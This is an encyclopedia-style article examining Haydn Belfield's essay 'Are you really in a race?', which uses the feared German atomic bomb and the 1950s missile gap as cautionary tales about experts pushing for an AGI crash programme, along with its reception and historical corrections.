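# Haydn Belfield's essay "Are you really in a race?" on Szilárd, Ellsberg and the AGI race

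## What the essay argues and how it was received

Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* discusses two American weapons programmes of the mid-twentieth century and what people who work on AI might learn from them. Belfield posted it in May 2022 on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main discussion site of a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many of the movement's members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and some have built careers around preventing one. Belfield wrote for them, though he said in the comments that he also had in mind a machine learning researcher who knew little history.

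Belfield knew these readers well, having worked since January 2017 at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to humanity's survival. Before that, according to the University of Oxford's *Haydn Belfield*, he was a researcher for a Labour member of the shadow cabinet and the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism. His Oxford doctoral research is on why some arms control regimes succeed and others fail.

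The essay's subtitle refers to the "cautionary tales" of Leo Szilárd and Daniel Ellsberg. Szilárd, a Hungarian-born physicist, conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and kept the idea secret for six years. In 1939, according to *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard*, he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about German nuclear research and urged an American effort to counter it. By 1945 he was publicly opposing using the bomb on Japan and, according to Physics Today (1987), arguing that American policy would lead to a nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union.

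Daniel Ellsberg belonged to the next generation. He was an analyst at RAND, a think tank that did secret work for the US Air Force, and he advised the White House on nuclear war. He is best known for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Belfield draws instead on Ellsberg's 2017 memoir, *The Doomsday Machine*, about his earlier work against a Soviet missile threat that barely existed. Most of the essay's facts come from that memoir and Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*.

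### The argument

Belfield calls a crash programme with very large funding a *sprint*. His benchmark is spending about 0.4% of GDP in the peak year, as the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb) and the Apollo programme both did. When a reader asked whether the United States and Germany hadn't been racing until 1942, he answered that they had been to some extent, but not in a sprint, since Roosevelt approved serious funding only in October 1941. Another comment reads, "I suppose sprints start out as jogs." That is a fair point, because anyone who looks only at peak spending will recognise a sprint late.

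In the late 1950s Americans talked of a "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads. Belfield calls the earlier fear of a German bomb an "atomic gap", and he uses "AGI gap" for a rival's supposed lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

With those words in hand, the argument runs as follows.

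1. Able and well-meaning experts believed that their country was racing a powerful totalitarian enemy. For Szilárd's generation it was Nazi Germany, and for Ellsberg's the Soviet Union.
2. Because they believed this, they called for a sprint and then went to work on it.
3. The enemy was not sprinting. By Belfield's account the Nazis decided against a large bomb programme in 1942, and the Soviets decided against a large ICBM build-up in 1958.
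4. The main effect of each American sprint was therefore to bring dangerous weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and by around five years for ICBMs.
5. AI experts could make the same mistake over an AGI gap.

The argument depends on the second step more than it seems to. If the US government would have sprinted whatever the scientists advised, their error made little difference to when the weapons arrived. Belfield thinks it "reasonable to assume" that neither sprint would have happened as it did without expert advocacy, and he presents his figures for how much time the sprints saved as estimates.

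Belfield fears that at some point in the next few decades, people who work on building AGI, making it safe or governing it will become convinced that they face an opponent who is careless about safety and likely to misuse the technology. Even if they don't think this opponent is ahead, a "non-negligible" chance that it will reach AGI first, which he puts at more than 10%, is enough for them to call for a sprint of their own and join it. The sprint would have a yearly budget of about $84 billion (0.4% of a $21 trillion economy, roughly the American one around 2020). He thinks the most likely version is an American project, perhaps with close allies, begun out of fear of a Chinese one.

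The 10% figure broadens the meaning of "gap". Those who feared a missile gap thought the Soviets were ahead or soon would be, whereas an AGI gap in Belfield's sense can open while the other side is well behind. Sprinting could therefore be a mistake even if the experts' odds are sensible, since a rival might have a one-in-ten chance of getting there first without running a crash programme. One commenter argued that even less is needed to make people feel they are in an existential race. If the main danger is that somebody builds an AI they can't control, the mere existence of an opponent is enough, even one who isn't prone to misuse.

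Belfield draws three lessons:

- Make sure you are actually in a race, because good information about what the rival is doing is worth a great deal.
- Be careful when people insist on secrecy, because it can keep a false gap alive and push doubters aside.
- Don't give up your power as an expert too easily, because a sprint needs scientists to argue for it and then to do the work.

Rohin, a reader, couldn't see how the third lesson followed. He pointed out that the atomic scientists had used their power very effectively, but for the wrong goal. Belfield replied that he should have spelled the lesson out, and that he had two moments in mind. Before a sprint begins, scientists shouldn't tell themselves that it is inevitable and that they may as well cheer it on in the hope of shaping it. Once it is under way, they can leave if the race turns out not to exist and they have no say in how the project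 runs. The second piece of advice is more demanding, and Belfield noted that only one scientist had resigned from the Manhattan Project and that Ellsberg knew of only one person who left the later thermonuclear bomb programme.

Belfield concedes that the atomic scientists were "arguably right, ex ante" (judged by what they knew at the time) to back a project that would deter Hitler from using a bomb. He also accepts that some secrecy is justified, for instance to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading. He acknowledges that governments have sometimes underestimated a rival, as when American analysts expected the Soviets to need a decade to build a bomb, and have sometimes judged one correctly. He says he does not deny the two worries behind talk of a race with China, which are that the country has few AI safety researchers and that an authoritarian state would misuse AGI.

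Belfield made his largest concession in the comments, after a reader named Stefan questioned whether anyone could draw general lessons from two chosen cases. Belfield agreed that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate as a study of how often states sprint by mistake, but said he had meant it as a cautionary tale. He didn't want readers to conclude that "all sprints are wrong", and he allowed that people like him might someday feel they had to back one. He wanted them to stop at that moment and ask, "wait am I in an Ellsberg situation?" This narrower claim is much easier to defend, since one well-documented case is enough to show that such a mistake can happen.

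### One-sided sprints and two-sided races

People who discuss the essay often conflate two claims that Belfield emphasizes very differently. His main claim is that a mistaken belief in a race can lead one side to sprint alone. He summarizes the consequence in the two cases as to "unilaterally speed up dangerous developments". On this account, no one else was racing, and the harm came from the weapons arriving early.

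The other claim is that the sprint then leads the rival to race too. Political scientists call this the *security dilemma*, in which one state acts to protect itself, another becomes alarmed and responds, and both end up less safe. Belfield says that the American ICBM build-up "played straight into" this dilemma and intensified the nuclear arms race. He later suggests that mistaken races in general could be a subset of security dilemmas, but doesn't develop the idea much further.

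The claim that a sprint was one-sided needs different evidence from the claim that it drew the rival in. A historian making the first claim has to show what the rival was doing when the sprint began, and that the sprint would not have happened anyway. The second claim requires an explanation of why the rival later changed course. This usually takes evidence of how the rival government made its decisions, because it might have expanded its forces for other reasons.

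The two claims also have different consequences for anyone trying to follow Belfield's advice. If a mistaken sprint stays one-sided, someone who checks three years in can still see that the other side isn't racing. If it provokes the other side, the false belief gradually becomes true, and someone who checks will find a real race and may well conclude that the alarmists were right from the start. Belfield's first lesson is therefore most useful before a sprint begins, because checking later may not help if the second claim holds.

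### Reception and later work

The essay won a second prize of $5,000 in the 2022 EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which rewarded good criticism of effective altruism's ideas and work. The contest drew 341 submissions, 31 of which won prizes. The judges called the story compelling and liked how concretely Belfield had described a path to catastrophe and tied it to history. They thought many people should take the point more seriously. But they found the advice vague and weren't sure how much of it people in the movement already accepted. Their summary blurred the distinction between the two claims by describing a story about how clever people with good intentions can "end up in a harmful arms-race dynamic", which suggests that both sides were racing, although Belfield had mostly described one side racing alone.

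The charge of vagueness is partly fair. Belfield lists signs to look for, such as top researchers who stop publishing, the location and use of large computing facilities, and government spending. But he wants people to be "highly confident" that a rival is sprinting before they back a sprint themselves, and he gives no figure for that confidence and no guidance for when the evidence is mixed. A commenter whom Belfield addressed as Christian challenged him on this point, arguing that scepticism isn't obviously the right response when nobody knows what an adversary intends. Christian thought people should instead weigh the possible outcomes, which in the 1940s included a Nazi monopoly on the bomb.

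Christian was almost certainly Christian Ruhl, with whom Belfield published *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in July 2022. The article states the thesis more carefully and addresses it to governments. "Not all 'sprints' for new military technologies are mistaken," they wrote, adding that even a mistaken one may do no great harm. They borrowed the political scientist Charles Glaser's term *suboptimal arming* for a build-up that is "poorly matched" to the state's security environment. By this standard, a government can be wrong about its rival's programme and still have armed sensibly, given the dangers it faced and what it could know.

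The verdict on the atomic scientists also changed, from "arguably right" in May to "surely right" in July to lead the sprint in 1942, given their limited intelligence about Germany. This puts less blame on the scientists' judgement and more on the quality of their information, and the advice accordingly shifts towards collecting intelligence vigorously and interpreting it soberly.

Belfield and Ruhl also gave a reason, not in the original essay, to expect trouble with AI in particular. They cited the AI expert Missy Cummings, who argues that a country can fake advances in AI fairly easily, and that others may then spend heavily trying to match abilities that nobody has. The article discusses AI in general and doesn't mention AGI.

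The Bulletin gave the article its 2022 Leonard M. Rieser Award. John Mecklin, its editor-in-chief, singled out the sentence about not all sprints being mistaken as a mark of "sophisticated, reality-based thinking". Belfield and Ruhl (2022) reproduced his remarks in *The Bulletin names Haydn Belfield and Christian Ruhl 2022 Leonard M. Rieser Award recipients*. People on the forum continued to link to the original essay. In November 2024 one did so in a post called "China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race", and another while discussing a US government commission's call for a Manhattan Project-style AI initiative.

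Belfield's later work makes it harder to read him as an opponent of large AGI projects. In September 2024, by then at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, he finished a long paper on how governments might control the most advanced AI, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). He repeats the warning about secrecy there, citing the Bulletin article, and suggests a culture of open debate "like 1950s RAND" as one remedy. RAND is an odd model, because its analysts believed in the missile gap even though Ellsberg remembered the arguments there as "gloves-off".

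The same paper develops a claim that Belfield only touched on in 2022. If one country launches a national AGI project, he writes, other states may fear for their security and "respond by racing", leading to shortcuts on safety. He compares three ways Western countries could build AGI, rather than concluding that nobody should: through private companies, a single government, or a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading firms. He ranks the partnership first for safety and for keeping the peace, but last for feasibility. It would train systems "on the path to AGI", at a cumulative cost he puts in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

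Belfield's case for the partnership doesn't flatly contradict his 2022 warning. He warned about a sprint that people begin because they wrongly think a rival may beat them, and his case for the partnership rests partly on the belief that the United States and its allies have a clear lead and could take their time. Still, in his outline, governments would invest more if a pilot project went well, and he doesn't make that decision depend on evidence that anyone else is sprinting. Agreements with adversaries come in the fifth and last phase.

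## The first case, the feared German atomic bomb

The chain reaction that Szilárd imagined in September 1933 depended on neutrons, the uncharged particles in the nucleus of an atom. He reasoned that if one neutron could trigger a reaction that released more than one, the reaction would spread by itself and give off a great deal of energy. He filed a British patent on the idea and asked the government to keep it secret. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), the historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace that Szilárd hoped officials would notice the patent and pay for experiments. Understandably, they didn't. Nobody knew of a reaction that behaved as he described, and he planned to start his search with iridium, which is far from uranium in the periodic table.

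In the winter of 1938–39, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, helped by the exiled physicist Lise Meitner, discovered the right reaction, the splitting of uranium nuclei, or fission. Szilárd quickly confirmed that fission releases extra neutrons. He asked physicists abroad not to publish anything about chain reactions. His American, British and Danish colleagues agreed, but Frédéric Joliot in France published anyway. Because the discovery was German, refugees like Szilárd had good reason to fear that Germany would be the first to use it.

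### What the Einstein letter requested

Belfield's timeline says that the letter of 2 August 1939 "advocates for setting up a Manhattan Project", but its proposals are far more modest. Einstein (1939), in *Einstein-Szilard Letter*, told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium now seemed almost certain. He thought it conceivable, "though much less certain", that this would lead to extremely powerful bombs, which might be too heavy for aircraft to carry. He suggested that Roosevelt choose someone he trusted to stay in touch with the physicists, perhaps unofficially, who would keep government departments informed, look for a supply of uranium ore and find money for university experiments, partly from private donors. Einstein offered little evidence about Germany, only that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over and that a senior German official's son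 worked at the Berlin institute that was repeating American experiments.

The economist Alexander Sachs delivered the letter on 11 October 1939, according to DocsTeach's *Letter from Albert Einstein to President Franklin D. Roosevelt*. Roosevelt set up a small committee to coordinate research. By early 1941 the committee had concluded that bombs were possible in theory but that nobody was likely to build one soon.

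The push came from Britain, where Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum in early 1940 on how a uranium bomb would work and what it would do. Reed (2025), in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, calls it the first technical description of nuclear weapons to reach senior officials on either side of the Atlantic. A British committee code-named MAUD concluded in 1941 that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty, although Britain could not. The chairman of the American committee received this report but didn't pass it on. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, came over from Britain to find out what had happened to it and persuaded several leading American scientists that it was right.

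One of them was Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took the uranium work away from the committee and sped it up, and Roosevelt approved it in October 1941. The army joined in late 1942, when the work turned from research to production and became the Manhattan Project. Bush expected it to cost $400 million, a fifth of the final bill.

Belfield acknowledges this history in a comment under *Are you really in a race?*, where he says that the United States "didn't really do anything" until an Australian scientist arrived in 1941. His timeline is still misleading, and the error matters because Szilárd is in the essay's title. In *A bomb without Einstein?*, Wellerstein (2014) doubts that the bomb's timing would have been very different if Szilárd and Einstein had never written their letter. He thinks the letter became famous partly because the government inserted copies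 into early printings of its official account of the project. Few people would dispute the need for the bomb if Einstein, the world's best-known pacifist, had thought it necessary.

Belfield's claim that experts made the difference still holds, but for different experts. The American programme made little progress until Frisch, Peierls, Oliphant and Bush, all scientists or engineers, intervened. But fear of Germany had existed since 1939 without producing a sprint. What changed in 1941 was that people in Washington came to believe a bomb would work.

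Fear of a German bomb still seems to have been necessary for the American project. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), the historian Mark Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of German uranium research.

### Who decided in Germany

Belfield writes that Hitler decided against a bomb programme in June 1942. He gives three reasons for the German decision:

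- Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the physicists thought a bomb would take three or four years, too long to affect the war.
- Germany was short of raw materials and workers, and needed both for other weapons.
- Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, couldn't guarantee that fission would not ignite the atmosphere.

Historians date the main decision earlier and attribute it to lower-ranking officials. The German army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, had run the uranium research since the start of the war. In late 1941 the invasion of the Soviet Union stalled, and the authorities ordered a stop to research that would not produce results in time. According to Walker's summary for the Deutsches Museum, Army Ordnance judged that the uranium work could not influence the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. Speer met the physicists in June 1942. Heisenberg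 was sceptical, and the Germans then gave up the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. In these accounts, army officials and then Speer made the decisions, not Hitler. The accounts also support Belfield's points about time and resources, but Walker's explanation does not mention the risk of igniting the atmosphere.

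Germany continued its uranium research after giving up on the bomb. Heisenberg told political leaders that uranium 235, a rare form of the metal, and the new element plutonium would make explosives of unimaginable power. He didn't promise a weapon in time for victory, but argued that Germany had to carry on because the Americans were probably working on the same thing. This persuaded Speer, who backed the project strongly. An Allied spy in the summer of 1942 would therefore have found an active German uranium project with a powerful new patron.

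Historians disagree about how far the German project had got. Walker thinks that American and German results were comparable until that summer, which gives some support to the reader who told Belfield that there had been a race until 1942. Belfield's reply about funding still holds, because two small research projects can be equally advanced without either being a sprint. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) argue that Germany never started a bomb programme. They cite an estimate of 10 million marks for the uranium project's wartime budget, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They say that nobody in Germany produced anything like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, so officials had no basis for deciding to build a bomb. An army report of February 1942 praised plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion, but its technical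 chapters showed that nobody had worked on it.

Both sides in this dispute accept that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required, which is enough for Belfield's argument. Popp and colleagues conclude that a uranium bomb was out of Germany's reach, but that a few plutonium bombs might have been possible by 1944 if an aggressive project had begun by about mid-1940. They put the odds of success very low.

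### What the Allies could have known

Belfield thinks accurate information in 1942 could have prevented a dangerous escalation. This is plausible because Speer decided against pursuing the bomb in June, only months before the Americans moved to production.

Some of the evidence against a German crash programme was in published research. Popp and colleagues count around 500 articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays in German journals during the war, many by the physicists whom a bomb project would have needed. Peierls went through the journals for the British and found no sign of a crash programme. Soviet scientists came to a similar view after reading a book on cosmic rays that Heisenberg had found time to publish. In March 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, came across a German paper whose authors seemed far behind, but he warned that it might be a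 deliberate deception.

He was right to be careful, because an enemy could have planted such a paper, so open journals could not be treated as proof. In *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed*, Watson (2018) makes the much stronger claim that Churchill's government knew "for well over a year" that there would be no German bomb and kept this from the Americans. Peierls's surveys show that British experts had good reason to doubt that Germany would build one, but not that they were certain.

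In late 1944, the Alsos Mission, an American intelligence unit following the Allied armies through Europe, found firm evidence that Germany had no atomic bomb. This made little difference because, Popp and colleagues write, the Manhattan Project had by then cost so much and gathered such momentum that stopping was out of the question. Work continued after Germany surrendered on 7 May 1945.

In July, Szilárd and about 70 other scientists signed a petition to President Truman. They reminded him that they had meant the bomb as a defence against Germany. They asked him to decide personally whether to use the bomb, and to use it only if Japan had refused to surrender. They warned that if rival powers acquired such weapons without any control, cities in the United States and elsewhere would be in constant danger of sudden destruction. Belfield says that James Byrnes, the secretary of state, kept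 the petition from reaching Truman. American aircraft bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August.

### How much sooner the bomb came

Belfield estimates that the sprint brought the bomb forward by perhaps a decade. He reasons that Washington would have found it harder to justify spending 0.4% of GDP on it in peacetime, and that the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, caught up in four years only because its spies had learned so much from the Manhattan Project. He says the Soviets had no serious programme during the war, but gives no figures. He wonders whether governments might have found it easier to agree on international control if the bomb had arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death in March 1953.

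Walker's book broadly supports this argument. He writes that without the threat of a German bomb, there would have been no American bomb in the summer of 1945 and no nuclear arms race straight afterwards, because it is difficult to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort unprompted. If so, the United States was racing alone during the Manhattan Project, and the project started a race with the Soviet Union. Walker doesn't say how long the delay would have been. Ten years seems too long, because the MAUD report would still have existed when the Cold War began, and governments would have had a motive to act on it.

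As early as September 1945, Bush, who had done more than anyone to start the sprint, warned Truman in a letter that a secret race on atomic bombs could lead to "a very unhappy world".

### Einstein's regret and the charge of hindsight

Belfield says that Einstein described his involvement as the greatest mistake of his life. This is close to what Einstein said, but it omits the justification he gave. Linus Pauling, a chemist and peace campaigner, visited Einstein in 1954 and wrote the remark down outside the house. In the version quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *How Dr. Einstein learned to stop worrying and love the bomb*, Einstein said he had made "one great mistake" in signing the letter recommending atom bombs, but that there was "some justification" in the danger that the Germans would make them. The letter hadn't recommended making bombs, so either Einstein or Pauling remembered it as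 bolder than it was. Einstein made the point more plainly in a 1950 book, quoted in CounterPunch's *Einstein's Atomic Regrets* (2019), where he wrote that he "never would have moved a finger" if he had known that the Germans would fail.

Belfield and Ruhl's article in the Bulletin attributes the same regret to Szilárd, but in the words Belfield quotes in the original essay, Szilárd expresses dread of the technology. After the first controlled chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942, he shook the physicist Enrico Fermi's hand and said he thought it would "go down as a black day in the history of mankind". He continued to work on the technology afterwards.

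Einstein's regret depended on something he could not have known in 1939. Christian therefore suspected the essay of hindsight. He wanted people to weigh the chance of a Nazi monopoly, and he thought the scientists and the American leadership had decided correctly given what they knew.

Belfield largely agreed, and called what they did between 1939 and 1942 defensible. But he maintained that better information in 1942 or 1943 would have been useful, and that the work continued even after the truth came out in 1944. Another reader asked whether it was then accurate to call the Einstein letter a "tragedy", as the essay does, since the tragic part was carrying on after the German project had ended.

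That reader seems right. The research by Popp and colleagues strengthens Christian's argument about the early years, because in mid-1940 a German bomb was unlikely but not impossible, and nobody in Britain or America could know that the Germans hadn't done the basic calculations. But it doesn't excuse continuing in 1945. The case is therefore a good example of people failing to stop a race, though not of people being foolish to start one.

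### What not sprinting would have looked like

One commenter doubted that anyone could have argued for delay in the middle of a total war. Belfield replied that the word "delay" makes a sprint sound normal, when it had taken enormous effort to get the Americans to start one. Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union had all seen that a bomb would take huge amounts of money, people and scarce materials and would probably come too late to matter. He said the alternative was easy to imagine, because the United States would only have had to behave like the other countries.

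This is a good answer to the claim that restraint was unthinkable, but the comparison has weaknesses. Britain's scientists concluded that the job was too big for Britain, urged the Americans to do it and offered to share their research. The other countries also had fewer resources to spare. By the end of the war the uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee were using close to 1% of American electricity, and the United States generated roughly three times as much electricity as Germany. A country with more resources may reasonably take a precaution that its neighbours can't.

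### Rotblat and the power of experts

The experience of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos from Britain, is the main evidence for Belfield's advice that experts should not give up their power too easily. In *Rotblat Account* (1985), he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, the project's commander, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat doesn't vouch for the exact words, but he was sure of the meaning. It shocked him because he had thought he was there to prevent a Nazi victory, and thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany.

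Rotblat stayed for some months more. He reasoned that if the Americans were taking this long, the Germans were unlikely to build a bomb first. But he couldn't rule out that they would find a shortcut, as he explains in a later recollection quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, a study of his life. Towards the end of 1944 he learned that Germany had abandoned its project, and he asked to leave.

The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that parts of it were invented, and the chief admitted that the file was worthless, but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. They agreed on the cover story that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. Ellsberg's version, which Belfield quotes, includes a threat of deportation that doesn't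 appear in this account.

Rotblat had asked other scientists why they stayed. They most often said they were curious to see whether the calculations were correct, and wanted to leave any debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that all of these scientists belonged to a minority with a social conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let somebody else decide.

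A forum reader called Pablo drew a separate warning from this, that people who have invested heavily in a project are slow to abandon it even when they learn there is no race. He argued that Rotblat had acted on information everyone at Los Alamos had, yet almost nobody else who had joined because of Germany left when that reason disappeared. Belfield agreed, and said that stopping a sprint is probably harder than not starting one. Pablo may overstate how much the others knew, since in Ellsberg's account Rotblat heard the news from a British associate. But anyone at Los Alamos could have worked out that Germany, under bombardment, probably couldn't build a bomb that was taking the Americans years.

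Rohin objected that the scientists had used their power effectively but for a mistaken goal. This fits 1941 well, when a few physicists and one administrator turned a stalled committee into a national programme. By 1944 individuals had less influence. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak that summer, and Rotblat's departure, with his reasons kept secret, changed nothing. This history supports Belfield's advice to think hard before joining the advocates more than his advice to leave later. Leaving might have worked if many had done it together and in public, but the order to Rotblat to keep quiet made that less likely.

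In his reply to Rohin, Belfield says the scientists also gave in too easily in 1945 over how and when to use the bomb, and that the pattern repeated in 1949. Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful thermonuclear bomb, but the government overruled them and they continued to take part. The only person Ellsberg knew of who left was his father, a factory designer, who kept his reasons secret too.

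## The second case, the missile gap, and what two cases can show

In August 1957 the Soviet Union carried out its first successful ICBM test, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on the same type of rocket. The United States had no working ICBM and would have to answer a Soviet attack with the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which might get fifteen minutes' warning of an incoming missile. American officials feared that a few hundred Soviet ICBMs could destroy most of those bombers on the ground, and that the Soviet government could then start a war it expected to win, or threaten one and get its way.

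Belfield treats the Gaither Report of 7 November 1957 as the counterpart of the Einstein letter. The government had asked for advice mainly on how to protect civilians. The Security Resources Panel (1957), first led by H. Rowan Gaither, answered that civilians' safety depended above all on the ability of the Strategic Air Command (SAC) to deter an attack, and that by 1959 SAC might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles. The panel proposed raising the planned first force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600. Its most urgent measures would cost $19 billion over five years.

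Many of those measures had nothing to do with matching Soviet missiles. The panel wanted bombers that could take off faster, more airfields to spread them over, hardened shelters and better radar. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, made the same point in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, an essay available from Air & Space Forces Magazine, where he complained that Americans confused deterrence with matching the enemy's ability to strike first. So even someone who believed in the gap had a good alternative to racing to build missiles.

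The panel admitted that it had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities. It had noticed that the Soviets were building few long-range bombers and inferred that they were probably moving their effort into missiles. The guess was reasonable, but it meant the panel counted evidence of Soviet weakness in one weapon as evidence of strength in another.

Politicians soon took up the theme. In August 1958 Senator John F. Kennedy told the Senate that the most dangerous years of the "gap" would probably be 1960 to 1964 (*Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, in the Senate, August 14, 1958*).

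### Which estimate ended the gap

Ellsberg first worked at RAND in the summer of 1958, when the secret forecasts were at their worst. The Air Force and the CIA expected several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), forecasters predicted that the Soviets would build 500 missiles a year because they assumed Soviet industry could match American industry.

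The forecasts fell as the feared date came closer. The first row below comes from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), the second from the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), and the third from the September estimate published in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961).

| Date of estimate | CIA or agreed figure for Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
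|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | No more than a few | At least 120 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | Accepted the agreed figure | About 50 |

Belfield's timeline gives 7 June 1961 as the date of a new National Intelligence Estimate, the agreed judgement of the US intelligence agencies, which reported that only four Soviet ICBMs had been observed. That date belongs to a different estimate, in which the agencies still agreed on 50 to 100 launchers, although they couldn't confirm the location of a single launch site outside the test range. They said the figure rested largely on their "sense of the tempo of the program".

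The correction came in September, after new satellite coverage. On 6 September the CIA's acting director, General Cabell, told the White House that the earlier estimate of 50 to 100 was "probably too high" (*Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*). A new estimate later that month put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers, with the upper figure allowing for sites that the satellites had missed.

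Ellsberg's figure of four missiles is therefore below the official range. He told The Real News Network that he learned it in September from someone at the Pentagon, although he wasn't cleared to know it. The American Prospect (1994) also gives a figure of four, all at Plesetsk in northern Russia, and attributes it to a 1961 estimate. The September analysts did accept that the Soviets might be able to fire only a token salvo from a few launchers, at the test range and perhaps at Plesetsk. The number may have been in one of the passages that censors cut from the published text.

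His figure for the American side, about forty, is easier to confirm. A table in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists 36 Atlas and 6 Titan missiles in mid-1961, as well as 80 Polaris missiles on submarines. Whether the Soviets had four launchers or 25, they could not have disarmed the United States.

Belfield's claim that the Soviets decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958 needs more qualification. The September analysts thought Soviet leaders had decided at about that time to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, while working urgently on a better model. The analysts still expected the Soviets to want several hundred ICBMs. On this reading, the Soviets postponed a build-up. Meanwhile, they had deployed some 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Western Europe.

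Ellsberg went further, arguing that a government bent on world conquest would have made a crash effort between 1959 and 1962, its only chance of being able to disarm the United States with missiles. Cabell's memorandum supports part of this, since the CIA now believed that the Soviets could have deployed considerably more ICBMs and had chosen not to. This is good evidence against a plan for an early surprise attack, but weaker evidence about what the Soviets hoped to gain by threatening Europe, or by boasting of missiles they didn't have, as their leader Nikita Khrushchev did.

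### Whether fear of the gap brought ICBMs forward

Belfield estimates that the sprint brought forward the "development and stockpiling" of ICBMs by around five years. Development needs to be considered separately from stockpiling because it began well before the missile gap.

A committee under the mathematician John von Neumann turned Atlas into a development programme in 1954, and work on backups for its parts grew into Titan in early 1955, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*. In September 1955 the council debated how hard to push ICBM development (National Security Council, 1955). Herbert Hoover Jr., speaking for the State Department, compared the ICBM to the Manhattan Project and wanted to try every approach, even if that meant waste. The treasury secretary, George Humphrey, preferred what he called a sensible approach over a crash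 programme. President Eisenhower had let the council know that he didn't want a Manhattan-type project.

He nonetheless gave the ICBM "the highest priority above all others" a few days later, according to the CIA's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) and Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile (IRBM) Programs* (1960). The first American test failed in June 1957, four months before Sputnik. Fear of the missile gap can't have brought the invention forward by five years when the United States was already flying prototypes.

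The case that the missile gap affected the number of missiles is much stronger. In August 1957 Eisenhower approved a lower priority for Titan to save money, but in January 1958, after Sputnik, he restored its top priority. The planned force then grew from 13 squadrons to 20 in December 1958 and to 27 in January 1960. Some of that growth might have happened anyway as the missiles were shown to work, but the timing fits Belfield's account. A more accurate version of his claim would be that the gap gave the United States a larger missile force sooner, though how much sooner is unknown.

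The 1955 decision is a complication because it also rested on fear of a rival, and that fear was sensible. Eisenhower's council cited the Soviets' known progress and warned of the gravest consequences if they got a working ICBM well ahead of the United States. The Soviets did test one successfully first, by fifteen months. American officials were right that they were in a race to develop the missile, but they overestimated how many the Soviets would then build. Anyone asking "are we in a race?" in 1957 could truthfully have answered yes about developing the missile and no about building it in large numbers.

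Christian Ruhl made a similar point in the comments, noting that the Soviets had seemed about to dominate in rockets at the time of Sputnik. Belfield agreed that the Americans' actions from about 1957 to 1959 were defensible.

### The build-up after the correction

The public learned that the gap was doubtful before the intelligence agencies had settled on a number. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, told WGBH that by February or March 1961 the new administration had concluded that the gap favored the United States. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, said so at an informal meeting with reporters, which embarrassed the White House because Kennedy had campaigned on the issue.

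The deliberate announcement came on 21 October, when Gilpatric told a business audience in Hot Springs, Virginia, that American forces were superior. Time reported that Kennedy and the State Department had approved the speech. In American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986* (1986), Gilpatric said that he had aimed the speech partly at the Soviet Union, which was challenging Western access to Berlin, and partly at America's allies.

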